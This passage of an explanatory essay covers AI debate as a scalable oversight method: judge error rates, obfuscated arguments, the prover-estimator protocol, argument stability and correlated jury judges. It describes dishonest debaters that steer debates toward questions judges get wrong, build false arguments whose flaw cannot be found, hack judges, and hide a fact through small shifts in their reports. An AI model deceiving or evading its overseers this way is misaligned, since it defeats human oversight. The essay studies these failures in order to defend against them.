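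In practice, Bob's set would be far too large to write down. Hilton and Irving suggest freezing a copy of Bob and asking it about each question separately, with no memory of the others. The judge can test the copy on sample questions to check that it doesn't reject too many. If ε is 1%, it should reject about 10 in every 1,000. However, the copy would need to have worked out much of the debate in advance, and Hilton and Irving don't know how to avoid this.

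### One per cent of which questions?

The biggest problem is deciding which questions ε refers to. Researchers would naturally measure people's error rate on ordinary questions, but trained debaters may ask very different ones. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, and Alice has learned to steer every debate into that 1%. People then give a wrong answer to every question they are asked, although their measured error rate is still 1%. The result depends on what Bob can overwrite:

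| Rule | Answers Bob can overwrite in this debate | What happens to Alice's false argument |
|---|---|---|
| No overwriting | None | It wins |
| 1% of ordinary questions | All | It loses, but so would a true argument using the same questions |
| 1% of the questions that debates produce | 1% | It wins if it can survive losing 1% of the answers |

The second rule stops the false argument but may make debate useless. A reader of the proposal pointed out that the questions relevant to any one problem are a tiny fraction of all questions. Questions about zebrafish genes, for example, surely make up less than 1% of the questions people ordinarily answer. If Bob chooses his set after hearing the topic, he can overwrite every answer about zebrafish genes and defeat any argument about them, true or false.

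The third rule leaves Bob too little power unless people are right on nearly all the questions that debaters put to them. Developers can at least record these questions, and interface researchers could then give them to other people and measure how often they answer incorrectly. The researchers would have to repeat the measurement as training continued, since training against a judge can change which errors remain.

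The same reader asked how anyone could measure ε on questions without known answers. Irving replied that developers can sometimes get better answers by spending more, for instance on a team of experts with plenty of time, and use those answers to check ordinary judges. He also suggested raising ε until debate stops making progress on a task they care about, such as safety research, and then lowering it a little, though he conceded that this option "isn't amazing".

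Comparing judges with experts misses the mistakes they share. If judges disagree with experts on 3% of questions and both are wrong on another 2%, the judges' measured error rate will be at most 3%, but their true rate could be 5%. Irving's second option sets ε according to how much error debate can tolerate, regardless of how often people are wrong. If people are wrong 5% of the time but debate stops making progress when ε reaches 2%, the developer will set ε too low and may never find out.

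*Can we trust the judge*, a forum essay, proposes asking judges to rate the truth of each sub-claim in a debate and state their confidence. Researchers could then calculate d′, a measure from signal detection theory of how well judges distinguish true claims from false ones, and check whether judges' confidence matches their ability. They would learn more from this than from a single verdict. But judges could have a good average d′ even if nearly all of them fail on a few kinds of claim, and a trained debater would look for those claims.

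### A false argument whose flaw nobody can find

Hilton and Irving's rule gives Bob power over the human answers, but he also has to know where Alice's argument goes wrong. In 2020, Beth Barnes described how a debater can prevent this with an obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw neither side can locate. Such arguments had appeared in debate experiments without anyone planning them.

Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is actually the product of two large primes. She divides the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that the number isn't prime, so they know that at least one of her claims is false. But to identify which one, Bob would have to find a factor, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for numbers this large. If he picks a range at random, Alice divides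 it into ten smaller ranges, and he has to guess again.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and a colleague had earlier avoided the problem by making debaters write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. In the programming example, Alice would have to document every part of the code in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism.

In the prover-estimator protocol, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this process on that sub-claim until they reach a question a person can answer. If Alice is right about the direction, her reward increases with the size of Bob's error.

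Suppose a false argument has ten parts, and both debaters know one is wrong but not which. Bob can say that each part is 90% likely to be true and that the argument as a whole is certainly false, without contradicting himself. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and she earns little. If she splits that part the same way, his next estimates will be off by about one point at most. Alice therefore no longer benefits from an argument whose flaw neither debater can find.

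An honest Alice can still win. If Bob gives false estimates, they will eventually conflict with each other or with a person's answer. The rewards grow each round, so catching him late makes up for earlier losses. But Bob may need a lot of computing. The proven limit on how much he needs rises more than eightfold with each extra sub-claim in a split, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

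### How fragile can an argument be?

The protocol also rejects some true claims. Bob can cast doubt on many parts of an argument at once, so Alice needs an argument that doesn't depend too heavily on any of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this stability and measure it with a number, ρ. If each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × δ, even if the errors occur where they affect the conclusion most. An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong, and three of its authors later corrected the mistake.

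Suppose 66 of 99 published studies support a drug, and Alice claims that most of the studies do. At least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn her claim, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4. If only 50 of the 99 support the drug, one wrong study would overturn the claim, so ρ is 50. The city's analysis of its congestion charge has a ρ of 20, because all 20 of its facts and forecasts had to be right.

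Human errors grow in the same way as they pass up through an argument. With ρ at 4 and three levels of sub-claims, a 1% error rate in people's answers could make the final conclusion wrong up to 64% of the time:

4 × 4 × 4 × 1% = 64%

This is a worst case, but a dishonest debater would try to bring it about.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same kinds of problem. Alice splits her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that ρ is above an agreed limit. Otherwise he picks a sub-claim at random, with odds that depend on how much each one matters, so he doesn't need to know which is false. If Alice is lying about the 99 studies, at least 17 of the 66 she cites must be wrong, so a random choice finds one about a quarter of the time.

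With three levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie on each attempt. To be 95% sure of catching one, the debaters would have to repeat the process about 190 times, each ending in one human judgment. This is much less work than checking all of the roughly 970,000 (99³) questions at the bottom of such an argument, but more than *Debate is efficient with your time* requires, because there Bob has the computing power to find any flaw himself.

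Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better as long as human judgment is a black box. Bob and the judge will always need roughly ρ^d answers, including any Bob looks up himself, where d is the number of levels in the argument.

The proof assumes that people make no mistakes. If they wrongly reject 1% of true answers, an honest Alice will lose at least one of 190 attempts about 85% of the time. Asking three people each time and taking the majority answer would lower that chance to about 6%, if their errors were random and independent. Majority voting wouldn't help with a question that most people get wrong.

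Li and colleagues mention related work by Chen and others (2026) on computations that still give the right result when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. This resembles Hilton and Irving's requirement, except that the fraction is of the answers actually used, not of ordinary questions. A computation that tolerates errors in 1% of its answers has a ρ of roughly 100 or less.

All of these protocols need people to recognise whether a set of sub-claims settles the original claim. Xu and colleagues' AI assistant failed at this when it split a transcript about a manipulative tutor into ten questions about gardening. Interface researchers could remove an essential sub-claim from a sound argument and measure how often people notice.

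### Winning honestly and still misleading the judge

Even if debate always reached the right verdict, it could mislead the judge about something else. Holland and colleagues imagine a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater who also wants the judge to blame poor maintenance can choose evidence that proves the bridge is unsafe and also hints at neglect. The verdict is correct and every statement may be true, but the judge is also left with an impression of neglect that the debater intended and nobody challenged.

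In their mathematical model, Alice reports a probability at each step, and Bob can challenge any report that is clearly wrong. Alice shifts all her reports slightly up or down, depending on a hidden fact she wants to reveal. Suppose each report is typically off by two percentage points at random, and she adds one point. Nobody could detect this in a single report, but the average of 100 reports is typically off by only 0.2 points, so the shift is easy to detect. Alice can thus reveal the hidden fact over a long debate with almost no effect on her chance of winning.

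By the same arithmetic, letting Bob challenge the average of Alice's recent reports is a partial remedy. With a window of 100 reports, he can detect a shift a tenth as large as he could in a single report. In the proof, Alice's chance of winning a debate about a true claim is at least 60% if she reports honestly and less than 1% if her shift is large enough for Bob to detect over the window. The judge has to do more work, and the check covers only this kind of numerical bias, so it wouldn't stop a debater from choosing which true facts to mention.

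The model measures what a judge could learn from a transcript, which may differ from what people come to believe. Researchers could test this by showing two groups different but equally accurate arguments for the same verdict, then asking both about something the debate didn't cover. Carro and colleagues have asked judges a related question after a debate, though their aim was to test whether corrected beliefs carried over.

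### When several judges are better than one

Another approach is to use more judges. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the conditions of Condorcet's jury theorem, including that the judges choose between two options, vote independently, are equally competent, and are more likely to be right than wrong. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 64.8% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time.

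If all three always make the same mistakes, voting changes nothing. For cases in between, *SLMJury* (2026) gives a formula for how a panel's error varies, which implies that K judges whose errors have a correlation c are worth about

K / (1 + (K − 1) × c) independent judges

Suppose each judge on a panel is wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors were independent, any two judges would both be wrong on 1% of questions. If any two are both wrong on 5%, the correlation between their errors is (0.05 − 0.01)/(0.10 × 0.90), or about 0.44, and nine such judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

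Panels of AI judges often have this problem, as the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) suggests. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 on one test for panels made up of a single Qwen3 model, which would make nine judges barely more useful than one. In *SLMJury*, the best of ten mixed panels was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. Human judges may differ more from one another, but they also share misconceptions. Panels in Carro and colleagues' experiment did badly when most members started with a misconception.

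Juries might also protect against judge hacking, in which a debater wins by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. According to Carro and colleagues, a second 2026 paper by Voudouris and colleagues shows that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk.

A jury of diverse judges could be harder to fool than a single judge. Suppose each judge can be fooled on 10% of questions. If the judges' weaknesses are unrelated, a majority of three can be fooled on 2.8% of questions, and a majority of eleven on only about 0.03%. A debater who can steer the argument might still reach one of those questions, but would have a much harder time finding one. If all the judges share half of their weaknesses, however, a jury of any size can be fooled on at least 5% of questions.

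Researchers who test juries should therefore report how often judges are wrong on the same question, as well as how often each judge is wrong. They should test juries on questions chosen by trained debaters, because judges may share more errors on these than on ordinary questions. They should also collect votes before the judges talk to each other. When Carro and colleagues had panels of similar AI judges confer, judges in a correct minority gave up their answers more often than judges in a mistaken minority corrected theirs. In diverse panels, the pattern reversed.

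Unanimous approval is weak evidence if judges tend to miss the same false claims. *JuryProbe* (2026) tests a method for panels of AI judges that estimates when the judges are likely to miss the same false claim and checks their approvals in those cases against outside evidence. That can work for factual claims, but a forecast about a city's traffic has no such evidence.
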